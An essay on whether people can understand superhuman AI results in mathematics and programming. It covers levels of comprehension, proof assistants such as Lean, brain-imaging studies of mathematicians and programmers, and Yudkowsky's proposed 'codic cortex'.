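# Can people understand superhuman results in mathematics and programming?

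## What would it mean for people to understand a result that no person could have found?

AI systems now prove theorems and write programs that people had tried and failed to produce, so whether people can understand the results has become a practical question. Such systems show *specialised superhuman performance*, meaning results better than any person's in one field, whatever the system can do elsewhere. The restriction to one field matters because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues, AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels.

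People do mathematics and write software with *conceptual faculties*, the general human abilities to form, combine and reason with concepts. These abilities did not evolve for either task. *Transfer* is the use in a new field of abilities that evolved or were learned for something else. One view is that transfer works so well in mathematics and programming that people will be able to understand even superhuman results there. The opposing view is that machines built for these fields will work in ways people cannot follow.

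The first view could be right because finding a result and understanding it are different tasks, and understanding is often much easier. Finding the two prime factors of 8051 may take a while, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The gap can be enormous in research, where a proof may take years to find. The topologist Thurston (1993) observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that a specialist can often explain the proof of a significant new theorem to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes, though the paper takes hours or days to read.

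A machine result from May 2026 followed the same pattern. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among $n$ points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where the $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Some eighty years later, an internal OpenAI model disproved this with point sets for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026), then gave a simplified and somewhat more general proof of about four pages. Mathematicians use the word *digestion* for this work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a result that has already been proved.

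Most of the ingredients of that proof were already in the literature, so "no person could have found it" probably means that no person would have found it in a reasonable time. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose August 2026 survey *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes, attributed the machines' successes to wide knowledge and a willingness to explore paths that people would think unpromising. He also proposed a harder test: theorems whose methods are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". People would be able to understand a result that passed this test, even though they could not have found it themselves.

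### The optimistic argument

Assembled from its pieces, the case for lasting comprehension runs as follows.

1. People do mathematics and programming with general conceptual faculties.
2. These faculties have no sharp limit inside the two fields: given time, a person can learn any concept that a machine can use there.
3. So people can learn the concepts that explain superhuman results in these fields.

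Thurston gives the most concrete version of the first step by listing what mathematicians think with: language, vision and the sense of space and motion, everyday logic, intuition and metaphor, trained responses, and a feeling for processes in time. Hardly any of these are specific to mathematics. Students remember the quadratic formula as a chant, and topologists picture a homotopy (a continuous deformation) as something that happens while they watch. Brain research could undermine this step by finding that mathematicians depend on narrow machinery for number or shape. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues already complicate the claim that these ways of thinking are general. They propose that humans have several internal languages of thought, including ones for mathematics, music and shape, which rely on brain circuits distinct from the classical language areas.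 But they also hypothesize that all these languages work by recursively combining a small set of symbols, which is close to what the optimist's argument requires.

The second step is bolder. *Are human brains universal* defends something like it by separating what a mind can do from how efficiently it does it. The essay argues that a chimpanzee civilisation would never launch a rocket, however long it had, whereas a superintelligence seems only to do faster what human civilisation could do eventually. It concedes that a machine with a larger working memory (what a mind can hold in view at once) might learn abstractions too large for a human brain. *Why do people think humans are stupid* makes the same exception, but holds that people can overcome the limit. A reader of the first essay objected that geniuses already understand things most people cannot, and that it would be odd if the threshold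 of universality lay exactly at the level of the mathematician Terence Tao. Another reader replied that nearly anyone could learn one of Tao's theorems with a lifetime and experts on call, though nobody has tested this. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general.

People have understood mathematics for thousands of years, but that doesn't settle the question, because they also chose which mathematics to do. Wolfram Science's *Mathematics and the brain* suggests that some constructs may be common in mathematics because human brains find them easy to manipulate, and a machine need not be limited to those. The second step would fail completely if every proof of some theorem were too long for anyone to survey, or if nobody could divide some concept into parts small enough to hold in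 mind.

Steps 1 and 2 are about people, so even if both hold, step 3 needs a further assumption about results, which is that each has some concept behind it to learn. A theorem might be true only because a billion separate cases all come out right. Machine proofs that people still could not understand after years of study would count against step 3. Signs that machines organise mathematics differently would be weaker evidence against it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs in Euclid's *Elements* by the results they cite. AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. This is a difference of style, which people can learn. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, considers a larger change, in which reasoning machines alter the conceptual language of mathematics.

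Whether people could understand such a result also depends a good deal on whether the field is bounded. Chess is the usual example of a bounded field. A superhuman program still plays chess, and a strong player can go through the games of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program, and see what most of the moves are for. In an unbounded field, ability could keep rising until people could make no sense of what it produced. Yet even in chess, databases of solved endgames contain forced wins of fifty moves that no human idea explains. One can reply that these come from exhaustive search, and that greater intelligence would not make them any clearer. Mathematics and programming have features of both kinds of field. Their rules are fixed and few, so each step is as easy to follow as a chess move. But a proof can be any length and introduce any number of new definitions, so a person could follow every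 step without understanding the whole.

### Four levels of comprehension

"Understand" covers several achievements, which Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can help distinguish. Take any finite list of primes $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and let $N$ be their product plus 1. Some prime $q$ divides $N$. It cannot be on the list, because dividing $N$ by any listed prime leaves remainder 1. So no finite list contains every prime.

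*Checking* a result means establishing that it is correct, by hand or by program, without necessarily knowing why it holds. A person who runs a trustworthy proof-checking program on Euclid's argument and sees that the program accepts it has checked the theorem, even if they don't remember what a prime is.

*Following* means going through every step and seeing that each is right. This takes more, but a person can do it and still miss the point. Many students who have followed the proof wrongly believe that $N$ itself must be prime. For example, $2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13+1 = 30031$ is not prime, since it equals $59\cdot509$.

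*Grasping* a proof means being able to state its main idea, say why it works and rebuild the argument from it. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the idea is to construct a number that no prime on a given list divides, and then look at its factors. Euclid multiplies the primes on the list and adds 1, but someone who grasps the idea knows that subtracting 1 also works if the list has at least two primes.

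*Extending* means being able to use the idea on a problem it was not made for. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can be adapted to primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Multiplying any finite list of these primes together, then multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1, gives an odd number that leaves remainder 3. Its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1, because the product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1. So at least one factor leaves remainder 3, and it is new because no prime on the list divides the result. This level also includes knowing where the idea fails. Adding 1 instead of subtracting it doesn't work as a proof for primes that leave remainder 1, since a list containing only 5 gives $4\cdot5+1=21=3\cdot7$, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3.

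In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) give a precise account of what this scheme calls grasping. They propose that a person understands a proof exactly when she has rationally reconstructed its plan. The plan is a tree with the theorem at the root, where each goal branches into subgoals until only direct inferences are left. To reconstruct the plan, she has to recover the tree and reproduce for herself the reasoning that led from each goal to its subgoals. The account builds on Henri Poincaré's remark that most readers want to know why the steps come in one order and not another, and are unsatisfied as long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

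Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes a broader approach, on which all four levels find a place. For him understanding is a matter of abilities. To say that a student understands groups is to say what she can do with them: give the definition, recognise examples, apply the theorems. He illustrates the difference a proof can make with a fact about sums of two squares. Since $5=2^2+1^2$ and $13=3^2+2^2$, their product 65 must be such a sum as well, and it is: $8^2+1^2$. School algebra proves the general case,

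$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2)=(ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2,$$

and leaves it mysterious. The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ with $i^2=-1$. Each has a norm, $a^2+b^2$, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The theorem is then immediate. Both proofs are correct and a reader can follow either, but the second comes with a tool that number theorists use everywhere.

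Avigad counts the ability to discover a proof, and others like it, as part of understanding it. This seems to imply that no person can understand a result that no person could have discovered. But what people can discover depends on what they have learned. A student who has never met the Gaussian integers might never find the second proof, but might find it quickly after learning about them. So the requirement is best read as applying once people have the right concepts, when the route to the result should look like one they could have taken. Gowers makes the same allowance with the phrase "with hindsight".

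### What a proof assistant settles

Proofs can now be checked without a human reading them. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language such as *Lean*. In Lean, programs called tactics look for the steps, and a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". Tactics can be as complicated as anyone likes, and can include AI, because nobody has to trust them. They must produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, which the kernel then checks.

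Kernels are programs and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in kernel bugs in 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers. There were 36 by December, and Breitner wrote one that is itself formally verified.

People still have to read the statement. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean Language Reference). Euclid's theorem might appear in Lean as the claim that for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$ with $n \le p$. A person has to recognize that this means there are infinitely many primes. If somebody had carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the kernel would still accept a proof, but the theorem would not be Euclid's. A tool called comparator reduces how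 much people have to read. They write the intended statement in a short file they trust, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Someone must still read the short file and the definitions it depends on.

A kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't explain why the theorem holds. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, yet the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede would not call it a proof, because they require a proof to be intelligible and to give people insight. The dispute over the word seems less important than the desire to understand behind it,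 which is older than these machines. Thurston thought that when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computation in 1976, few people really doubted the result, but people wanted to understand it.

### Product and process, person and community

The *product* is what a system delivers, such as a proof, a program or a move. The *process* is the internal computation that found it. People can inspect both in a pocket calculator because, as Varoquaux points out, people specified all its rules. With a neural network, people can understand the product without understanding the process. Alon and colleagues can explain every line of the unit distance proof, but they cannot say why the model built its number fields by a slightly more awkward method (from what specialists call 3-towers) when a simpler one was available. Their only clue is a line in the model's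 written reasoning that mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler method.

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists goes away once we separate the result from how it was found, because pessimists are usually talking about the process and optimists about the result itself. Both can be right, but how far the optimists' point applies depends on the kind of result. A proof includes its reasons, at least in the sense that people can inspect every step. A chess move includes almost none, because its justification is the calculation behind it. A program is in between, since its text is complete but may not show why it works. The distinction helps little if the result is itself a trained network.

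"People can understand it" can also mean either that one person can understand the whole result or only that a community can do so collectively. Thurston described mathematical knowledge as living primarily in "the minds and in the social fabric of the community" and secondarily in written documents. He also noted that the everyday concepts of one subfield are often unfamiliar to mathematicians in another. If a proof draws on ten subfields, then, ten specialists might each understand a part without anyone understanding the whole. On Avigad's account, this can count as understanding, because a community can have abilities, such as extending a result, that none of its members has alone.

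This shared understanding can also be lost. As a young man, Thurston proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could understand. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field. He had published at least the most important of his theorems, but by 1993 he believed that few people understood anything close to what had once been the state of the art.

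## Which mental faculties do people use for mathematics and programming?

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that people do mathematics and programming with general conceptual faculties. Thurston based his list of these faculties on his own experience, and others disagree about the role of language, the first item on it. Albert Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thought, whereas the linguist Noam Chomsky thought mathematics originated as an abstraction from language. Brain imaging can test more directly whether mathematicians and programmers depend on a specialized brain system for language or number.

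Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The whole brain is active all the time, so researchers compare two tasks and look for areas that respond more to one than to the other. This comparison, called a contrast, is less informative when the two tasks are poorly matched.

Two sets of brain areas matter most here. The *language network*, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to spoken and written sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic or music. The *multiple-demand network* is the obvious candidate for a general faculty. It consists of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres that become active during many kinds of demanding task, such as keeping several things in mind, following an unfamiliar rule or resisting a distraction.

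People have been programming for less than a century, too short a time for the brain to have evolved circuits for it, so they must be using circuits they already had. The idea that a new skill takes over existing circuits is called *cultural recycling*. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use for Programming Skills* (Castelhano, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) credits the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators with pioneering it. The standard example is reading: as people learn to read, part of the visual cortex responds more to letters and less to faces. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2017) proposed that advanced mathematics also recycles existing areas, those for time, number and space. He also reported the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view that language lets people combine these old systems and get past their original limits.

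### Mathematicians judging advanced statements

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with the same level of education to find out whether advanced mathematics relies on language or on older circuits. The participants heard a short statement, thought about it for four seconds, and then pressed a button for true, false or meaningless. Seventy-two statements were from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." Another 18 were about nature and history, including one about what happened to debtors in ancient Greece.

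The mathematicians got 63% and 65% right on the two kinds of statement, so by this measure mathematics was no harder for them than nature and history. The humanities specialists did about as well on nature and history, with 64%, but scored 37% on mathematics, where guessing would have given 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about a mathematical statement, the same areas became active in both hemispheres, whichever branch of mathematics it came from. These areas were in the prefrontal cortex, the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back of the brain) and the inferior temporal cortex (low on the side). Geometry added a little extra activity. Meaningful mathematical statements activated these areas more than meaningless ones did, but the humanities specialists showed no such difference. The language areas responded while people listened to a statement but contributed almost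 nothing to the mathematical reflection that followed. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) found in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* that blind mathematicians use a similar network.

These results count against Chomsky's view, at least for adult experts. But the mathematicians used the same brain areas for topology that responded when people subtracted 2 from 7 or merely looked at numerals. This remained true after Amalric and Dehaene removed every statement that referred to number, even indirectly. Infants and untrained monkeys already have part of this circuit for quantity. A pessimist could therefore argue that advanced mathematics rests on an old and narrow number sense.

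Amalric and Dehaene don't go that far. They note that the areas coincide with the multiple-demand network, which people use for much besides mathematics. But they doubt that people use it for every kind of thinking, because the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest statements about nature and history. They suggest that the network supports flexible, abstract and novel reasoning, and contributes little when people reason from stored knowledge. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because although they chose facts that people were unlikely to know by rote, a judgement about ancient Greece still draws mainly on general knowledge. A stricter test would compare mathematics with equally abstract reasoning about another subject.

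### Programmers reading code

A person reading a program has to interpret the notation and work out what the program does. Someone asked to add the first three numbers in a list, for example, has to do the same sum whether the instruction is in code or in English. Earlier studies had mixed these two activities. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) separated them in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* by writing every problem both as code and as an equivalent English description. Participants read one version or the other and predicted the output.

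Twenty-four adults worked with Python and 19 with ScratchJr, a language in which children aged five to seven build animations from picture blocks. Ivanova and colleagues also gave each participant two short tasks to locate that person's own brain networks. They found the multiple-demand network by having participants remember the positions of squares on a grid, and the language network by comparing brain activity during reading of sentences and of strings of nonsense words. They therefore did not have to guess what an area does from its position alone.

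The multiple-demand network responded more strongly to code than to the matching English, for both programming languages and in both hemispheres. In the Python experiment, 17 of the network's 20 regions showed this effect. Difficulty probably doesn't explain it, since people generally took longer over the English. The language network responded less to code than to English. Its response to Python was stronger than its response to nonsense words, but its response to ScratchJr was not. The English words in the Python code don't seem to explain the stronger response to Python, because replacing the variable names with Japanese ones made no difference, even for participants who knew no Japanese.

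Ivanova and colleagues found no brain region that specialised in code. Every region that responded to Python also responded to a memory task involving squares. This would be expected if people used a general faculty to program, but the participants averaged only about six years of programming experience, and specialised regions might develop later.

*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studied a more experienced group of 15 programmers, who had programmed for an average of 11 years. They read a five-line Python function and an input, then judged whether a proposed output was correct. In the comparison task, they memorised scrambled lines of code. They answered more slowly on the scrambled code, so greater effort alone does not explain the extra brain activity for real code.

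Liu and colleagues then gave the same 15 people four other tasks to find out which of them code most resembles. In the formal logic task, a typical problem was to judge whether "If either not Z or not Y then X" agrees with "If not X then both Z and Y". (It does, because if X is false, then neither "not Z" nor "not Y" can be true, so Z and Y must both hold.) Two other tasks used similar pairs of equations and of English sentences. The last task was a standard test of executive control, in which people see three digits, such as 233, and press the button for the odd one out while ignoring its position.

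Code overlapped with logic significantly more than with mathematics, language or the digit task. Those other three overlaps did not differ significantly from one another, and only half of the programmers showed more overlap with language than chance would produce. This helps with the question that the study of mathematicians left open. Logic and the digit task both require people to apply rules, but code was closer to logic, so the overlap seems to depend on reasoning about quantities that a person has only named, such as X or `result`.

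The activity also carried information about the programs. A *for* loop repeats an instruction, and an *if* conditional runs one only if a condition is true. A classifier used the pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex to identify which of the two a programmer was reading, and was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was slightly more accurate using activity in parietal and temporal areas, and only a little better than chance using the early visual cortex. If the activity reflected only mental effort, its pattern would probably not differ between loops and conditionals.

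Ivanova and colleagues found a response to code in both hemispheres, while Liu and colleagues found it mainly in the left. Ivanova and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: comparing real code with scrambled code captures thinking about what a program does as well as reading its notation. In their own data, the thinking produced a stronger response on the left, as logic and mathematics do, while reading the notation used both sides. If this is right, programmers use broad executive resources to handle the notation and logical reasoning to follow the algorithm. Both samples were small, and Liu and colleagues call for the differences to be replicated.

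The evidence is less clear when more studies are pooled. Castelhano and colleagues compared 7 imaging studies of programming (166 participants in total) with 73 studies of calculation and 68 of reading. Programming looked more like calculation than like reading, but it clearly overlapped with reading too. Many of the programming studies used tasks such as finding bugs, and they generally did not separate the notation from the content, so it's hard to know what the overlap with reading consists of.

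### Students before and after a first course

Scans of experts can't show what their brain circuits did before training. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari made this point about the study of mathematicians in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* Learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming a mathematician might change how a person does arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced concepts to nonmathematicians and watching what happens.

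*Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* (Liu and Bedny, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind for programming. The researchers scanned 22 college students before and after a first one-semester course in Python. After the course, reading Python activated a reasoning network in the left frontal and parietal lobes, which the researchers had located with a separate task. Before the course, the students could not read Python, so they read plain English descriptions of the same programs, and these already activated the network. More importantly, the patterns of activity for loops and for conditionals already differed, and they shared information with the patterns recorded after the course.

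So the students seem to have learned a new notation for ideas they already had. This is the best evidence in this group of studies for transfer into programming, because it follows the same people as they learn. One weakness is that college students have had more than a decade of schooling, including algebra, so circuits that were ready before the course may not be innate. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, a study of how children continue patterns, suggests that a similar ability appears early, since children seem to infer small procedures that generate what they see. The other weakness is that loops and conditionals are among the simplest ideas in programming and have obvious counterparts in everyday instructions ("stir until it thickens"). A harder idea, such as a function that calls itself, might have no such counterpart.

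Training appears to refine how these existing areas represent a subject, which fits with recycling. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that the better programmers were at sorting code into categories, the more accurately researchers could read those categories from their brain activity. *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students taking an introduction to computer science course* describes a study at Princeton in which researchers repeatedly scanned students watching lectures during a 13-week course. It found that students whose brain activity came closer to a standard pattern learned more.

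### How general are the faculties?

Newer work on reasoning suggests that mathematics and programming do not run on the multiple-demand network alone, though that was the simplest reading of the earlier evidence. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, scanned 29 healthy adults during induction (discovering a hidden rule) and deduction (judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises). Induction engaged the multiple-demand network, but deduction used regions outside both that network and the language network. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a set of frontal areas for such reasoning that is also clearly separate from the multiple-demand network.

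*Deductive-reasoning brain networks*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, found that deduction involved widely distributed brain areas, which conflicts with the proposal that a few frontal regions form the core of logic. One possible reason is that the pooled studies could not separate the stages of deduction, in which a person takes in the premises, transforms them and reaches a conclusion.

If a distinct system for deduction exists, "general faculties" is a slightly misleading name for what mathematicians use. They would need at least two systems, one for guessing the pattern and another for seeing that the conclusion follows. But the optimist can accept this kind of specialisation, because a system that handles statements about X, Y and Z, whatever these letters stand for, is not tied to any subject. The optimistic argument would be weaker if the system worked only for quantities, or only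 for sentences about familiar things.

Patients with *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage, offer another way to test whether reasoning needs language. Kean and colleagues found that people with severe aphasia could still perform well on logical tasks. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* reports more mixed results. On a test where patients had to work out card-sorting rules from feedback, 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Patients whose main difficulty was with grammar often did well. Grammar therefore seems unnecessary for reasoning, while the role of word meanings is less clear. Brain damage that destroys comprehension may also reach nearby areas that reasoning needs, which would make language look more important than it is.

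### What predicts success in learning to program

If people use general faculties to program, those with stronger general faculties should learn programming faster. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues tested young adults with no programming experience and then gave them ten 45-minute Python lessons online. Among the 36 people who completed the training, the fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest.

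Before the lessons, the researchers measured fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar puzzles), working memory, aptitude for foreign languages, numeracy, and the electrical activity of the brain at rest (EEG). Afterwards they measured how fast each person had learned, the quality of a rock-paper-scissors program each person wrote, and the score on a multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage of the variance between people that each predictor accounted for.

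| Predictor | Speed of learning | Program written | Knowledge test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning and working memory | 13 | 58 | 31 | 34 |
| Language aptitude | 43 | 9 | none | 17 |
| Resting EEG | 10 | none | 20 | 10 |
| Numeracy | 6 | none | none | 2 |
| All predictors together | 72 | 67 | 51 | 63 |

General abilities have the largest share on average, and they matter most for writing a working program. Numeracy's share is only 2%, but on its own it correlated above 0.5 with both the speed of learning and the quality of the program, about as strongly as language aptitude did. Its share is small because Prat and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and credits each only with what the earlier ones left unexplained. People who are good with numbers also tend to be good at puzzles, and the regression attributed most of this overlap to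 the puzzles. The exact shares are also unreliable because each regression chose among six to eight predictors with data from only about thirty people.

Language aptitude predicts how fast people learn Python, even though the language network does little as they read it. These findings are compatible because Prat and colleagues measured learning, while the scans measured a skill that people already had. Ivanova and colleagues allow that language might help people learn to program even if they no longer need it afterwards. Aptitude for foreign languages also depends partly on general abilities, such as working memory. Liu and colleagues found that the programmers who processed language most strongly on the left side of the brain also processed code most strongly there, which hints at another link. The brain may learn to process code near the areas it uses for language without using the same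 circuits.

The team behind the before-and-after study says that everyone has the reasoning abilities that coding uses (OneNeuro Initiative, *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, Johns Hopkins University, 2025). That may be true, but those abilities are not enough to get every student through a course. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations in form and meaning when reading code* cites statistics showing that as many as half of the students who enrol in introductory programming courses worldwide drop out. Poor teaching, lack of time and lack of interest could all contribute, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are unable to learn.

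### Using general faculties and training them

Psychologists also use "transfer" to mean that training in one field makes people better at another. When the fields have little in common, as with chess lessons and school mathematics, they call it *far transfer*. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined many studies of training in chess, music and working memory. They found little or no far transfer in studies that compared trainees with people who had spent the time on another activity. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Ronny Scherer and colleagues got a more favourable result for programming. Students who learned to program also improved on other tests, but the gains were largest on tests close to programming and smallest in literacy and school achievement.

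Weak far transfer is compatible with people having general faculties, because a faculty can serve many fields without practice in one field improving it. A person uses the same eyesight and memory to learn the streets of Paris and the streets of Tokyo, yet knowing Paris is no help in Tokyo. Much of what experts acquire is local knowledge, such as the chunks (familiar patterns that memory handles as single units) that chess masters recognise on a board. The optimistic argument requires that people can learn a new field with the faculties they have, even if mastering one field doesn't help them with the next.

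This does affect how much work it will take to understand a result. A number theorist who wants to understand a machine's proof in topology can't rely on general mathematical ability and will have to learn a good deal of topology.

### What brain location can show about limits

In Amalric and Dehaene's study, the humanities specialists used the same number circuits as the mathematicians for simple arithmetic, but did little better than chance on the advanced mathematical statements. The mathematicians used the same brain areas for topology as for 7 − 2. If the location of brain activity hardly changes between primary school and research mathematics, we can't use it to predict the limits of a person's understanding.

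Even if mathematics or programming depended on a small area of the brain, that would not prove that people are close to a limit on what they can understand. Reading depends on a small and fairly specialised patch of visual cortex, and this places no obvious restriction on what people can read about. The reuse of older brain circuits for new skills does show that people can learn subjects for which they evolved no special circuits.

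Activity in a brain area during a task also doesn't establish that the task depends on that area. Ivanova and colleagues note that damage to parts of the left parietal cortex can impair people's ability to handle numbers, even though those parts show no preference for numbers in scans. Interfering with an area is more informative than observing its activity. The meta-analysis of deduction describes an experiment in which temporarily inhibiting Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe involved in language, disrupted language but left reasoning intact.

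The tasks were also small. Mathematicians had four seconds to judge a sentence, and programmers read five-line functions. This is closer to checking a fact or following a step than to understanding a proof. Ivanova and colleagues warn that large programs might use additional brain areas, just as stories engage areas that single sentences do not.

To learn about limits, researchers have to make a task harder and see how people's performance changes. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025) had people run small programs in their heads, and found that performance depended on how complex the program was. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) worked out more exactly what makes something complex for a person. Their participants memorised sequences of 16 sounds, each high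 (A) or low (B), then tried to notice when one sound was wrong.

All the sequences had the same length, but some had much shorter descriptions than others. For example, AABBABABAABBABAB is two pairs followed by four alternating sounds, all played twice. Al Roumi and colleagues wrote the descriptions in a small formal language with instructions to stay on the same sound, change to the other, or repeat a group, which can contain other groups. People did worse on sequences whose shortest description was longer. Across the sequences, the length of this description accounted for 95% of the variation in average accuracy at detecting wrong sounds. The brain areas involved overlapped extensively with those for calculation and much less with those for language, which fits the hypothesis of Dehaene and colleagues that people think by recursively combining a few symbols.

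This principle may not extend from sixteen sounds to a proof of several hundred pages. If it does, the difficulty of a machine's proof will depend less on its length than on whether it has a short description in concepts that the reader already knows or can learn.

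## Does the lack of an evolved sense for code or number limit what people can understand?

The brain studies suggest that people program with circuits that evolved for other purposes. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a pessimistic conclusion from the lack of an evolved system for code. He compared a human programmer to a painter who has neither sight nor a visual cortex and so has to work one pixel at a time.

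The comparison depends on how much the visual system does before a person starts to think. The eye has about 105 million light receptors but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to compress the signal. Its first layers turn brightness into local contrasts. The primary visual cortex then extracts orientation, motion, colour and depth, and later areas identify objects and their positions. Each layer works on the output of the one before.

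Yudkowsky thinks the main purpose of the layers of human visual processing is to recognise the same thing under different conditions. If a chess pawn tips slightly, every receptor in the eye may receive a different signal, but a person still sees the same pawn. Programmers have nothing like this for code, so they have to work out when two programs that look different do the same job. Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a *codic cortex*, a system that would do for code what the visual cortex does for light. Nobody designed one for today's coding systems, which are neural networks trained on examples, but training might produce something similar.

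### What a codic cortex would detect

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle makes a good example. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This short Python program prints a solution for `n` discs:

```
def move(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n-1, source, spare, target)
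        print(source, "->", target)
        move(n-1, spare, target, source)
```

The program moves all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. It moves the smaller stacks by calling itself, a technique known as recursion.

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) distinguished low-level, mid-level and high-level features of code. In the Hanoi program, low-level features would be facts about single lines. For example, `move` calls itself twice, each time with one disc fewer, and does nothing when `n` is zero. Yudkowsky's own example is a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that it points to anything.

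Mid-level features would combine several of these facts. The program must eventually stop, because `n` keeps falling until it reaches zero, and it does two equal jobs with a single move between them.

A high-level feature would belong to the whole program, such as the fact that it solves the puzzle or the number of moves it makes. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves for $n$ discs, then

$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(0)=0.$$

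This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general $2^n-1$, so ten discs take 1,023 moves.

People work out the purpose of code by reasoning from its individual lines. A codic cortex would detect every level at once, from the lines to the purpose, perhaps by running each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones and finding patterns in the results. It would not write code or judge whether a feature was useful. The visual system similarly detects the edge of a knife before a person thinks about cutting.

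The harder test is to recognise the same procedure in a different form. The Hanoi puzzle also has a solution without recursion. The solver treats the pegs as a circle, moves the smallest disc one peg round, makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc, and repeats. The smallest disc always goes the same way round, in a direction that depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. A program for this method would share almost no text with the one above, but it would make exactly the same moves. In a similar test set by Yudkowsky, a codic cortex should register two programs for the Fibonacci numbers, one recursive and one that uses a loop, as the same piece of code.

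People need an argument to see that the two Hanoi methods agree. The recursive program moves the upper $n-1$ discs from the source to the spare peg, and later from the spare peg to the target. Both times, the discs move one step in the same direction round the circle of pegs. So if the smallest disc always goes the same way round in the puzzle with $n-1$ discs, it also does so with $n$. The smallest disc makes the first and last move of each half, and the largest disc moves between the halves, so the smallest disc makes every second move. The moves in between are forced, because only one legal move leaves the smallest disc in place.

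Even a codic cortex would have limits. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky's proposal didn't require this ability. Vision works on natural scenes and fails on random pixels, and he thought that a system that handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. He also acknowledged that code is hard to perceive, since changing one bit can crash a program.

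### What would follow for comprehension

If Yudkowsky is right, an AI with a codic cortex could beat people at programming even if its general intelligence were below theirs. People could still understand much of what it found, even though they could not find it the same way. If the AI registered at once that the two Hanoi methods agree, it could output the argument above, or people could look for an argument themselves once they knew the conclusion. The argument above takes a few minutes to follow and requires no special sense for code.

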